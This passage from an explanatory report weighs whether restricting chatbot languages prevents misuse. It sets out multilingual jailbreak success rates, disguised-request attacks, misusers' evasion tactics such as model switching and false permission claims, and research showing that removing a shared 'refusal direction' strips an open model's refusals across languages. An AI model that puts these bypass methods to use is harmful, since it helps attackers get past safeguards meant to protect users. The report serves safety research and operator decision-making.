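For the three smallest models, the benefit of an English-only rule can disappear when attackers disguise their requests. The rule would greatly reduce harmful answers to plain requests in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 54 percent of them harmfully in Bengali and only 6 percent in English. But one of the disguised forms succeeded 94.5 percent of the time in English, so an attacker would have little reason to use another language.

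Claude Sonnet 4 shows the opposite pattern. It resisted both disguises in English, where its highest rate was 6 percent, but one of them reached 47.5 percent in Swahili. An English-only rule would therefore have lowered the highest rate by 41.5 points. If the operator also accepted Spanish, as the Miami clinic does, the reduction would be 28.5 points. Accepting Chinese, where the rate was 45 percent, would leave a reduction of only 2.5 points.

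GPT-4o graded all the answers. Native speakers checked samples of its grades, but the researchers had not yet found a native Swahili speaker. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't depend on Swahili, because Chinese and Turkish were nearly as weak.

Blocking a single language can also provide most of the benefit. With GPT-4o, the highest rate was 82 percent in Bengali, followed by 65 percent in Arabic. Blocking Bengali alone would have lowered the highest rate by 17 points. The English-only rule lowers it by 21 points but also shuts out speakers of eight other languages.

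#### Newer models and agents

Later tests found smaller differences. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An automated attacker pursued each harmful task in seven languages, trying up to ten strategies in each language.

| Model | Best single language | English | Benefit of English only | Success in at least one of seven languages |
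|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 89.2% (French) | 85.2% | 4.0 points | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.8% (Hindi) | 44.3% | 8.5 points | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.8% (Urdu) | 59.7% | 9.1 points | 81.8% |

In the researchers' statistical analysis, French, Ukrainian and Urdu were clearly easier to exploit than English with Gemini 3 Flash. No language was clearly easier to exploit than English with the other two models, so the benefits of restricting languages for those models may be due to chance.

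The last column describes an attacker who tries every language on every task. With GPT-5.1, this attacker's success rate is 33 points higher than that of someone who uses only English. But trying seven languages means up to 70 strategies instead of ten, and 60 more attempts in English would have raised the English rate too. The 33 points are therefore an upper limit on what an English-only rule could prevent.

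In September 2026, *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* reported another case in which restricting languages would have had no benefit. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a disguised request succeeded 89.7 percent of the time in English. Versions that required an answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic succeeded 83.3, 73.3 and 69.0 percent of the time. Each rate comes from about 30 requests, so the order of the languages is uncertain, but there is no sign that switching from English helped the attacker.

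### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a capable, persistent person who knows which language works best. It also assumes a perfect detector, so a real restriction prevents less misuse by someone who finds messages the detector misses. It covers only the languages researchers tested, and the model's safeguards could be weaker in an untested language than in any of those.

The rates are averages over many requests, but an attacker may want an answer to only one. In the safety institutes' joint exercise, 98 jailbreaking attempts succeeded in Korean but failed in English. Blocking Korean would have stopped those attempts regardless of the average rates, at least until the attacker reworded them.

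The formula also counts a vague harmful answer the same as a detailed one. Yong and colleagues noticed that the English jailbreak prompt produced more detailed instructions than translated requests did, so an attacker forced back to English may get more useful answers.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show how the benefit can vary, but an operator would have to repeat the tests on its own model to know how much misuse a restriction would prevent.

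### What if most misusers give up?

Operators can object that few people who misuse a chatbot are as capable or determined as the formula assumes. Someone who sees an "English only" notice may simply leave. How much misuse a restriction prevents then depends mostly on what people do after they are blocked.

Suppose 100 people each send one plain harmful request in Bengali to Llama 3.1 8B. At the rates Atil and colleagues measured, about 54 would get a harmful answer. The table shows what would happen under an English-only rule, depending on how those people reacted to it.

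| Reaction to the block | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| All 100 give up | 0 |
| All 100 send the plain request in English | 6 |
| 80 give up and 20 send a disguised request in English | 19 |
| 50 give up and 50 send a disguised request in English | 47 |
| All 100 send a disguised request in English | 95 |

How much misuse a restriction prevents depends on how people respond to it. It prevents nearly all the misuse if most people give up or translate the request back into an accepted language, but very little if half of them learn to disguise their requests. People can reword or disguise a request in any accepted language, and the better-known methods are easy to find.

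When an operator removes a route, even a determined attacker has to spend time finding another. If someone is watching for failed attempts, each one also gives the operator another chance to notice the attacker and close the account.

A shorter list of languages also makes testing more precise. An operator with 1,000 test requests can send 500 in each of two languages or 50 in each of twenty. If the true rate of harmful answers is 10 percent, the margin of error is about 3 points with 500 requests and 8 points with 50. Reviewers can also read a larger share of the conversations. The formula leaves out these gains, which may matter more to a small operator than the few points the rule takes off the best attack's success rate. The gains depend on the operator doing the tests and reviews.

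### How real misusers behave

No operator appears to have published a count of misuse attempts by language, so outsiders cannot tell how often people use translation to avoid refusals. Available reports show how common misuse attempts are on one public service and how some serious misusers work.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two pilots of a chatbot that answers questions about British public services. It reports 508 jailbreak attempts among about 26,500 questions, or roughly one in 52. The chatbot's safeguards blocked all 508, though the count can't include attempts that nobody recognised. The publication doesn't break down the figures by language.

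*Keep going bro you've got this*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, examines recovered logs of what malicious users had typed into AI tools. Most of these users persuaded the models with simple, unverified claims that they had permission. Others split up a task or described it in neutral words. Cisco Talos does not list translation among the methods of evasion.

Several of these users wrote in languages other than English, including Turkish, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. They seem to have done so because these were their own languages, not to evade refusals. Since they also meant to cause harm, they fit neither of Deng and colleagues' two groups. An English-only rule would have interrupted the user who wrote almost entirely in Turkish, until they started using a translation program. It could also have interrupted a French speaker who wrote the AI's standing instructions in English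 but added notes in French to the same file and used French for voice input.

Scammers often need English text because their victims read English. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes groups that used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more like a native speaker's. Under an English-only rule, they could still get English messages by writing their requests in English.

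#### Switching methods and services

Some people who misuse AI models keep trying after a refusal. Cisco Talos describes a person building a tool to knock websites offline who argued with the model at length after it began to object. A Spanish speaker looking for weaknesses in payment apps switched models after the first refused to help, and the second, which had no safeguards, did the work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors continuously test the company's safeguards. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, scientists got around controls meant to keep out users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. A language check would be much easier to get around than a regional block, because a user would only need a translation program.

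Check Point's *The agentic era arrives* reports that misusers compare providers' restrictions and trade advice on avoiding them. Many still prefer commercial models, because running a model on their own equipment can cost from $5,000 to more than $50,000 and gives worse results. A restriction could therefore push some of them to another commercial provider, which would help the operator that imposed it but wouldn't reduce misuse overall.

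These reports can't show how many people give up after a refusal. Security companies write about notable cases, and Anthropic states that the cases it reports are not typical. Someone who tried one request in Bengali, was refused and left would not appear in the reports.

### Where the benefit is large, small or nil

A restriction prevents deliberate misuse most effectively when the service runs a small open model and most people trying to misuse it send undisguised requests. An English-only rule had a benefit of 36 to 48 points against such requests on the four open models that Atil and colleagues tested. The benefit can also be large when a model resists disguised requests much better in English than in other languages, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, provided that any other accepted language is about as well protected as English.

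With newer commercial models, the measured benefit is usually small. It was between 4 and 9 percentage points in the agent tests. For plain single messages to Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's website, the harmful-answer rate was at most about 3.3 percent in each of the seven languages tested, so the benefit there can't exceed about 3.3 points. It could be larger for an untested language.

A language restriction prevents no misuse when a disguised request works at least as well in an accepted language as in any other, as with both Qwen2.5 models. It also doesn't stop someone who is willing and able to use a model without safeguards.

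Determined attackers are unlikely to target the Miami clinic, since its chatbot offers them little that a general one doesn't. Its restriction mainly affects patients such as the mother writing in Haitian Creole, and how much harm it prevents depends on how often the model would give them dangerous answers. The clinic would learn more about that by having a Creole speaker check the model's answers to a hundred typical patient questions than by looking at attack success rates in Afrikaans or Zulu.

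## Who is excluded and what it costs them

An English-only chatbot in the United States could shut out as many as 29 million people, and accepting Spanish as well would probably let in more than half of them. Those still excluded may lose a few minutes if they reach an interpreter. If they take the question to an unrestricted chatbot instead, they still face the risk the operator was trying to prevent.

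### How many people a list leaves out

According to the Mendoza Firm, a law firm, 74.1 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home. Of these, 39.1 percent, or about 28.9 million, speak English less than "very well", the official test of limited English proficiency. The figures appear to come from the Census Bureau's 2024 survey. The Migration Policy Institute put the number with limited proficiency at 25.9 million in 2015. Operators can now use newer data from the Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), which came out in October.

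The figure of 28.9 million people with limited English proficiency probably overstates how many couldn't use an English-only chatbot. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, the category includes people who say they speak English "well", and many of them could type a simple question. But the survey covers only speaking, so the figure also leaves out some people who speak English very well at work but would struggle to write about a rash or a rent dispute.

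Adding Spanish to an English-only service would reduce exclusion the most. The Independent reports census figures showing that almost 22 percent of US residents aged five and over spoke a language other than English at home and 13.2 percent spoke Spanish, so Spanish speakers made up about 60 percent of the group. If limited English is as common among them as among the rest of the group, a service that accepts English and Spanish would exclude about 11.6 million people, compared with 28.9 million for English alone. If the other languages on a list of twenty covered half of those 11.6 million, nearly six million people would still be excluded. The US Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025) covers more than 500 languages and language groups, so even a long list would omit most of them.

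National totals are a poor guide for a local service. In California, 44 percent of residents spoke a language other than English at home, compared with 2.5 percent in West Virginia. Vendors' lists of supported languages also don't follow local need. The table shows whether the languages of some large groups are among the 12 that Meta supports in Llama 4 and the 20 that LLM Guard's detector can label.

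| Language and place | Speakers | Llama 4's 12 | LLM Guard's 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole, Florida | 426,000 | No | No |
| Portuguese, Florida | 139,000 | Yes | Yes |
| French, Florida | 103,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Polish, England and Wales | 611,000 | No | Yes |
| Romanian, England and Wales | 472,000 | No | No |
| Bengali, worldwide | 230 million native speakers | No | No |
| Hausa, worldwide | 100 to 200 million | No | No |

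The Florida numbers come from Axios (2025), which used census data for 2017 to 2021. If speakers of each language have limited English at the national rate, either list would open a Florida service to about 95,000 Portuguese and French speakers who need it and exclude about 167,000 Haitian Creole speakers. The true split may differ because the rate varies between languages. An operator that built its list from Amazon's content filters, which AWS has tested in Haitian Creole, would reach the Haitian Creole speakers too.

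*Speaking Everyone's Language*, a blog post by the software company Japeto, cites the 2021 Census for England and Wales, in which about 5 million people, or 8.9 percent, had a main language other than English or Welsh. Most spoke English well, and only about one million said they spoke it badly or not at all. This measure of poor English is stricter than the American one, so the two totals are not comparable.

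Worldwide counts of Hausa speakers are even rougher. Inuwa-Dutse, whose 2025 study appears below, gives a figure of over 100 million, while the figure in a 2026 study is over 200 million. Even with the lower figure, a twenty-language list without Hausa and Bengali excludes languages with at least 330 million speakers combined. Some of these speakers also write English, French or Hindi and could use the service in one of those languages.

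### Writing in a weaker language

About 45 million people in the United States speak another language at home and speak English "very well". An English-only rule can make the service worse for them even though it doesn't exclude them. Axios notes that many use English at work and another language with their families, so they may prefer to ask about a child's illness or a parent's pension in that other language.

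A chatbot's answer depends on how well the user can describe the problem. A patient who would write "a tight, burning pain that comes when I climb stairs" in Spanish may manage only "pain in chest" in English. The chatbot might ask for the missing details, but the patient would have to supply them in English too. Jake Richards, a British justice minister, gave a similar reason for letting prisoners choose between English and Welsh. He told the Commons in November 2025 that prisoners "can express their views and needs better in their preferred language", according to Westminster Brief's record of the exchange.

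Local names are a particular problem. In northern Nigeria, one common rat poison is called Shinkafar Bera, roughly "rat's rice". Its active ingredient is a form of aluminium phosphide. A parent whose child has swallowed some may speak good English and still not know the chemical's name. If she writes in English but uses the Hausa name, her message will pass an English-only rule as long as the Hausa words don't cause the detector to misclassify it. But the model may fail to identify the product.

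The rule also discourages bilingual people from mixing languages, which is how many of them normally write. Lemofouet and colleagues point out in their review that code-switching is common in African communities, although safety researchers often study it as a form of attack. A person whose mixed-language message is rejected must avoid words that come naturally or give up on the service.

### What people do after a rejection

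Someone whose language is blocked can write in another language, ask a relative, use a different product, find a professional or do nothing. The restriction reduces harm only if these alternatives are, on average, safer than using the chatbot in the blocked language.

Suppose the Miami clinic receives 1,000 questions a year in Haitian Creole, and its chatbot would cause harm in 40 cases if it answered every question. The table uses invented rates to show what happens when the clinic blocks Creole, with and without a telephone interpreter line.

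| What the person does next | Share harmed | People, with interpreter line | People, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an interpreter | 1% | 700 | 0 |
| Asks a relative | 5% | 100 | 300 |
| Uses another chatbot | 6% | 100 | 400 |
| Does nothing | 8% | 100 | 300 |
| **People harmed** | | **26** | **63** |

Blocking Creole prevents 14 cases of harm if there is an interpreter line and adds 23 if there isn't. The chatbot is equally dangerous in both cases, so the clinic could not determine whether blocking reduces harm by testing the chatbot alone. The clinic would also need to know how many people call the line after seeing the notice, which it could find out by comparing the number of blocked messages with the number of calls.

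#### Health information

The mother in Miami is entitled to a free interpreter, but she may not use one if she doesn't understand the notice or has to wait too long. If her child has a fever at two in the morning, she may ask a neighbour or use a general chatbot instead.

A relative who knows the language well may not understand the medicine. The patient may also have reasons to hide the problem from the relative, especially if it concerns pregnancy, HIV or violence at home. Federal health rules issued in 2024 reflect these concerns by restricting when a clinic may rely on accompanying adults to interpret and allowing it to use a child only in an emergency.

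If the mother asks a general chatbot, her neighbours won't learn of the question, but the safeguards may be weaker than those on the clinic's chatbot. The clinic can write instructions for its own chatbot, limit it to approved medical sources and have a nurse review conversations, but it can't do this for a product she finds on her phone. The documented cases of dangerous advice in Hausa came from a model that anyone could use through a public website.

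#### Public benefits

A person who doesn't get a clear answer about benefits may never apply. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, a report on GOV.UK Chat, cites an estimate by the consultancy Policy in Practice that about £24 billion in British benefits and other support goes unclaimed each year. The reasons include stigma, complicated rules and people not realising they qualify. The estimate gives a sense of how much money is at stake, but it doesn't separate out language barriers, so it can't be used to calculate what a language restriction would cost anyone.

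Josephine McCartney, who runs The Childhood Trust, told the magazine that someone who didn't know how to get child benefit or housing support "would probably just go onto Google AI". This was her expectation, and she wasn't talking about people blocked by a language check. Those people would plausibly do the same, though, because they already have a search engine on their phones that answers in many languages.

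Lizzie Cho, head of the London charity Nova New Opportunities, expected GOV.UK Chat to help many people but feared that those in the most urgent need might be left out. Nova's clients often distrust the authorities, and some worry that the government will use what they type against them. At Nova's workshops, staff sit with people and explain an app. A rejection notice could confirm a client's suspicion that the service wasn't meant for her, and a relative or charity worker might then struggle to persuade her to try again.

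An unreliable answer can do similar harm. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told Big Issue that he would be concerned about any answer that discouraged people from asking for social security. A chatbot that wrongly told a Romanian speaker she didn't qualify could harm her more than one that sent her to a telephone adviser.

Links to sources also protect people unequally. According to the October 2025 record of GOV.UK Chat from DSIT, the UK technology department, every answer links to the guidance it came from, which users are supposed to check. A benefits chatbot that answered in Romanian could include the same links, but if the guidance was in English, users who read little English would be the least able to check the answer.

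#### Asylum and humanitarian advice

An Afghan asylum seeker who writes to a charity's chatbot in Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, may get no answer, because Persian is missing from both lists in the table above. In the United States, a person generally has one year from arrival to apply for asylum, so someone who gets no answer and does nothing can lose the right to apply, unless they qualify for an exception.

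Asking a relative has its own risks. A cousin who arrived five years earlier may describe rules that have since changed. The applicant may also have to explain persecution over religion or sexuality, or violence within the family, and may be afraid to tell anyone from the same community. Using a general chatbot avoids telling someone in the community, but it leaves a record of what the applicant said with a company that has no duty to them.

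There is less evidence here than for health or benefits. The closest measurement is the safety institutes' test in Farsi, the Iranian variety of Persian, where the answer was acceptable in English but not in Farsi in about 4 percent of cases. The test used harmful requests, so it can't measure how often a chatbot would get an asylum deadline wrong. It does show that major varieties of Persian can be tested, and a charity that serves Afghans could ask a Dari-speaking caseworker to check answers to the questions she hears most often.

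### Poison described as food in Hausa

The best-known example of harm to someone a chatbot does serve comes from *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025). GPT-OSS-20B is a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Inuwa-Dutse, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield, questioned the unmodified model in Hausa through its public website.

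Inuwa-Dutse asked the model to explain the importance and human health benefits of each of two poisons sold locally, the rat poison Shinkafar Bera and the insecticide Fiya-fiya, which contains cypermethrin. The model described both as good to eat. He surveyed 61 people to show how obvious the error would be to local people. Sixty recognised the products as toxic, and the other had not heard of them.

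Judging by the published examples, the model seems not to have learned the words. It misidentified Fiya-fiya as moringa leaves and described them as healthy. It misidentified Shinkafar Bera as a kind of locust and began listing the nutrients in 100 grams. Moringa leaves and locusts are both edible, so each answer would have been fairly harmless if the identification had been correct. Inuwa-Dutse comments that "I don't know" would have been enough.

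He thinks instead that the failures occurred because the model had learned to prioritise fluent Hausa over truth and safety, and because polite phrases such as "mun gode" (thank you) weakened its safeguards. The study doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare the same questions with and without the thanks, or in Hausa and English. The questions were also worded as if the poisons had benefits, which may have led the model to invent some. He reports that the failures occurred on every run but doesn't give the number of runs, so the study shows that such answers are possible but not how common they are.

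Other mistakes fit the simpler explanation. Asked when farmers should plant *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a local cake), the model gave planting dates in May and June. It interpreted the Hausa for bad breath as a phrase about rumours and invented a history of conflict between Hausa and Fulani people arising from it. A patient asking about bad breath could have received that answer.

The cause matters because it affects which safeguards would work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help if it fails to classify the request as dangerous. A guard model might also pass the answer, which would read as praise for an edible leaf. Someone who knew what Fiya-fiya was would spot the error at once. This is a strong argument for having speakers of a language test a model in that language before patients use it.

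#### A model with little to offer

A newer Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), describes a model that was safe mainly because it was useless. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests in Hausa. Another model, Gemini, graded the answers.

Before any further training, Qwen refused all 500 harmful requests, but Gemini rated the language of 96.2 percent of these refusals as poor. Often Qwen had failed to engage with the question. On the harmless requests, Qwen scored 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness, with a partly helpful answer counting as half. It refused only 9.6 percent of them, so its low score came mostly from unhelpful answers.

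Blocking Hausa on a service built on this model would take very little from Hausa speakers. Blocking a language that a model handles well takes away much more, and the strongest current models score nearly as well on knowledge tests in some African languages as in English. Excluded speakers therefore lose more as models improve, even if the list of languages stays the same. An operator that justified its list with tests of an older model may be taking much more from them than it realises.

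### Which choice is fairer

Supporters and opponents of language restrictions can both claim to be protecting speakers of less common languages. Supporters object to giving these speakers a service with weaker safeguards, and opponents object to denying them the service.

The first argument for blocking is that the same safety standard should apply to speakers of every language. If the Miami clinic wouldn't offer English speakers a chatbot that nobody had checked, it shouldn't offer one to Creole speakers, who haven't agreed to be its test subjects. Wrong dosing advice is also more dangerous under the clinic's name, because a patient may trust it more than the same advice from a random website.

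People on this side can also point out that availability is a poor measure of fairness. A Hausa speaker who asks about a poison and reads in her own language that it is nutritious would have been better off with no answer. Counting her as "included" would hide the harm. And if every operator launches in untested languages, none has much reason to pay for the tests.

Critics of blocking reply that the operator is at fault for the missing test, but the patient is the one harmed. The clinic chose to test English and Spanish, and could have paid a Creole speaker for a few days' work. Blocking can also make the gap permanent, because a clinic that rejects every Creole message may never learn how many patients would use the service, what they would ask, or whether the answers would be good. An operator that judges by its logs will underestimate the harm from blocking, since the logs record dangerous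 answers but almost nothing about people who give up and stay ill.

Critics also object to the operator deciding on the patient's behalf. The clinic knows little about her alternatives, but she may know that her sister is a nurse or that she has nobody to call. In their survey, Yong and colleagues recommended warning people about languages without safety training, which would leave the decision to her. Even with a warning, though, she would have to weigh her alternatives against a risk that nobody has measured. She can't judge how unreliable the answers are, and the clinic may not know either.

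The researchers who documented the Hausa failures did not propose blocking Hausa. Inuwa-Dutse calls for safety data in low-resource languages, work with local experts, and testing in those languages before a model is released. Lemofouet and colleagues tried to improve the model through training. Both treat exclusion from safety work as the injustice, and blocking a language without a plan to test it would continue that exclusion.

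The two sides disagree more about facts than about values, and an operator can often find out those facts: how bad the answers are, what people use instead, and how soon someone will test the language. The severity of a mistake also matters. Someone given the wrong opening time wastes a journey, and a benefits office can often correct a wrong decision later, but advice to eat rat poison may kill someone before anyone notices the mistake. For dangerous subjects, blocking is the fairer choice when people can quickly reach someone who speaks their language. If their only alternative is another untested chatbot, blocking protects the operator more than it protects them.

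### What the law requires in the United States

US federal law generally requires organisations that receive federal money to give people with limited English some means of access, but it doesn't require every chatbot to accept every language.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal financial assistance. Courts and agencies have applied the national-origin ban to some language barriers. The law covers a state benefits office or a clinic that takes federal funds, and it applies to the whole funded program, including any chatbot. A company isn't covered simply because it offers a chatbot to the public. A clinic whose chatbot blocks Creole could still provide access through an interpreter.

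A blocked person would find it hard to win a lawsuit under Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue only over intentional discrimination. A rule adopted for safety that happens to affect some national groups more than others would usually not count as intentional discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed the provisions on unintentional discrimination from its own Title VI regulations, which weakened federal enforcement.

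Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 applies the same ban to health programs that receive federal money, health programs run by the federal health department, and the insurance marketplaces the law created. Regulations issued in 2024 require these bodies to take reasonable steps to give meaningful access to each person with limited English who is eligible for their services or likely to be directly affected by them. They must provide free, timely language help. The Miami clinic would find it difficult to defend a rejection notice that offers no other way to get help. A notice in Creole with a working interpreter line would be much easier to defend.

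The 2024 regulations also require a qualified human translator to review any machine translation the clinic uses for text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, or where accuracy is essential. A live chatbot that translates its English answers into Creole can't easily meet that requirement when the subject is a child's dose. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to a model that writes directly in Creole, because nothing has been translated. The regulations thus make it risky for the clinic both to leave the mother without help and to give her unreviewed medical advice.

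#### The 2025 order on official English

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. The order revoked Executive Order 13166 of 2000, which had required federal agencies to plan for people with limited English and to write guidance for the organisations they fund.

The 2025 order lets the heads of federal agencies decide which services to offer in other languages and doesn't require them to withdraw any. An agency could therefore make its own chatbot English-only without violating the order, although other laws might still apply. An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so Title VI and section 1557 still bind clinics and benefits offices, which may receive less federal guidance on how to comply.

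Some states and cities have expanded language access while the administration narrows the federal government's role. The Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Shrinking Federal Role, State and Local Governments Step Up Efforts* (2026) counts nine states and 31 local jurisdictions that have adopted new language-access laws or policies since 2020. An operator therefore has to check both current federal regulations and the rules where its users live.

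### Welsh and other languages in the United Kingdom

British law gives Welsh much stronger protection than it gives any immigrant language. The Welsh Language Act 1993 is based on the principle that public bodies should treat Welsh and English equally when they conduct public business in Wales, as far as is appropriate and reasonably practicable. Under the Act, schemes setting out what they will do are written by public bodies, including some that operate across the UK, such as the research funder UKRI. According to a Cabinet Office written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, each government department follows its own scheme.

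Many public bodies in Wales now follow Welsh language standards under a law passed in 2011. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Welsh language standards* (2021) describes these as legal rules that require bodies to treat Welsh and English equally and provide services in both. The commission answers Welsh letters in Welsh, without extra delay. The Welsh Language Commissioner enforces the standards and decides which ones apply to each body.

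The 1993 Act predates modern chatbots, but government departments have applied their Welsh-language duties to digital services. DWP Digital (2018), the technology arm of the benefits department, cited the Act when it launched a Welsh version of the Universal Credit website for Wales's roughly half a million Welsh speakers. The tax authority's app lets people complete their tax return entirely in Welsh, according to the Welsh Language Commissioner. The standards for councils and the Welsh Government require apps to work fully in Welsh, so a chatbot inside one would be hard to exempt. Whether a department that follows a scheme could exempt a chatbot depends on the scheme's wording.

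A Welsh council that copied a vendor's language list could breach its legal duties. Welsh is missing from Llama 4's 12 languages and from the 20 that LLM Guard can label, so a council using either list would reject messages the law requires it to welcome. Neither the Act nor the standards bind a private company merely because it offers a chatbot in Wales.

Speakers of Polish or Romanian have no equivalent right to use their language. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds of race, which includes nationality and national origins, but it doesn't list language separately. The benefits department reads the Act as giving it a duty to provide translation and interpreting, according to a May 2025 parliamentary answer reproduced by Beyond the Vote. The department describes this duty in terms of access to its services, so it could probably comply by offering a telephone interpreter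 while keeping a chatbot in English.

Almost all adult Welsh speakers also speak English, so the Welsh-language duties mainly protect their freedom to choose which language they use. The roughly one million people in England and Wales who speak English badly or not at all have a greater practical need to use their own language, but a weaker legal claim to do so. An operator that accepts only the languages the law names would serve Welsh speakers but could still exclude most people who speak little or no English.

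## Why refusals weaken in some languages and how training can repair them

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The small open models that researchers have examined often recognise the harm but still don't refuse. Several kinds of training can make these models refuse far more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but many also make them less capable or cause them to refuse more harmless requests.

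### Recognising harm without refusing

The two failures look the same in a model's answers, so Aziz, Hanif and Koto examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages for *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). Six of the languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) were low-resource, each making up less than 0.1 percent of the Common Crawl web archive. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in these six.

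Each layer of a model turns a message into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Aziz and colleagues used them to measure harmfulness in four steps:

1. They recorded the activations at the last token of each request, at one layer of the model.
2. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, and did the same for harmless requests.
3. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave them a "harmfulness direction".
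4. They scored each new request by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

For a request x, the score is

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the list of activations, v is the harmfulness direction, and the dot has the same meaning as in the language detector's formula. In this sense, a model recognises harm if harmful requests reliably score higher than harmless ones.

The direction was derived only from high-resource languages, but it also separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. Aziz and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused.

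However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. Harmful requests score 8 in English but only 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones score 1 in English and 0 in Swahili. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages, yet the model never refuses in Swahili. Real scores overlap, and a real model has no single cut-off, but Aziz and colleagues found the same downward shift in all three models.

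They also tested whether the direction affects refusal or merely accompanies it. Removing the direction from the activations in high-resource languages cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in the other two models. Strengthening it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though these languages needed a larger increase.

The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of recognition can't explain many of the failures, but recognition could still be weak in some languages. Adding the direction also didn't produce refusals for every request. And a model can't recognise harm in a word it can't interpret. The model that mistook a Hausa insecticide for moringa leaves would have been unlikely to refuse, however strong its refusal signal was.

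### A refusal signal shared across languages

Much of what makes a model refuse seems to be shared by many languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction from English requests by the same kind of subtraction. When they removed it, models complied with far more harmful requests in all 14 languages tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect, and compliance approached or exceeded 90 percent in the other languages where the model had refused reliably.

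Wang and colleagues found that the directions from different languages were roughly parallel. They attributed the remaining gap between languages to poor separation of harmful and harmless requests outside English. Aziz and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete, because they found usable separation in languages where the models still didn't refuse.

Because refusals in different languages rely on a shared signal, anyone who downloads an open model can use English examples to remove most of its refusals in many languages at once. Better multilingual safety training in an open model therefore protects the users of a service that runs it, but does little against a determined person with their own copy.

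Only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik (a close relative of Persian) and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia), using Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table measures how clearly the model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its maximum is 1, and a score near 0 means the two groups overlap heavily.

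| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | Not applicable | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |

The English direction more than halved harmful compliance in Tajik and Bashkir but left it above 40 percent. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir did not reliably weaken refusals in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that the extent to which languages share the signal depends on how well the model already refuses in the language used to compute it.

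These low separation scores don't necessarily contradict the high AUC figures, because this kind of score depends on overall distance and can be low even when one direction distinguishes harmful requests well. Aziz and colleagues didn't test Tajik or Bashkir, and Ivanova used a larger model, so it is unclear how well models recognise harm in those two languages. None of the three studies included Haitian Creole.

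Strengthening refusals may also affect how a model handles the language. Many repairs assume that a model's safety features are separate from the features that identify a language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined this assumption in three model architectures and found that it is not entirely correct.

### Strengthening the signal without retraining

If a model recognises harm but its signal is too weak, an operator can strengthen the signal while the model runs. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the model's activations to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The software adds the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones. They set the classifier's threshold for each language with only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The table shows average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages.

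| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed in the four languages checked, and answers took at most about 2 percent longer. But Llama still answered about half of the harmful requests. It also needed examples in the target language, because with examples only in high-resource languages it did worse than before.

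In 94 percent of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had misclassified the request as harmless, so better calibration might help. In 68 percent of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly flagged the request, but the model answered anyway. GPT-4o-mini labelled the refusals and was more likely to mislabel an answer as a refusal than the reverse, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

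### Fine-tuning on example answers
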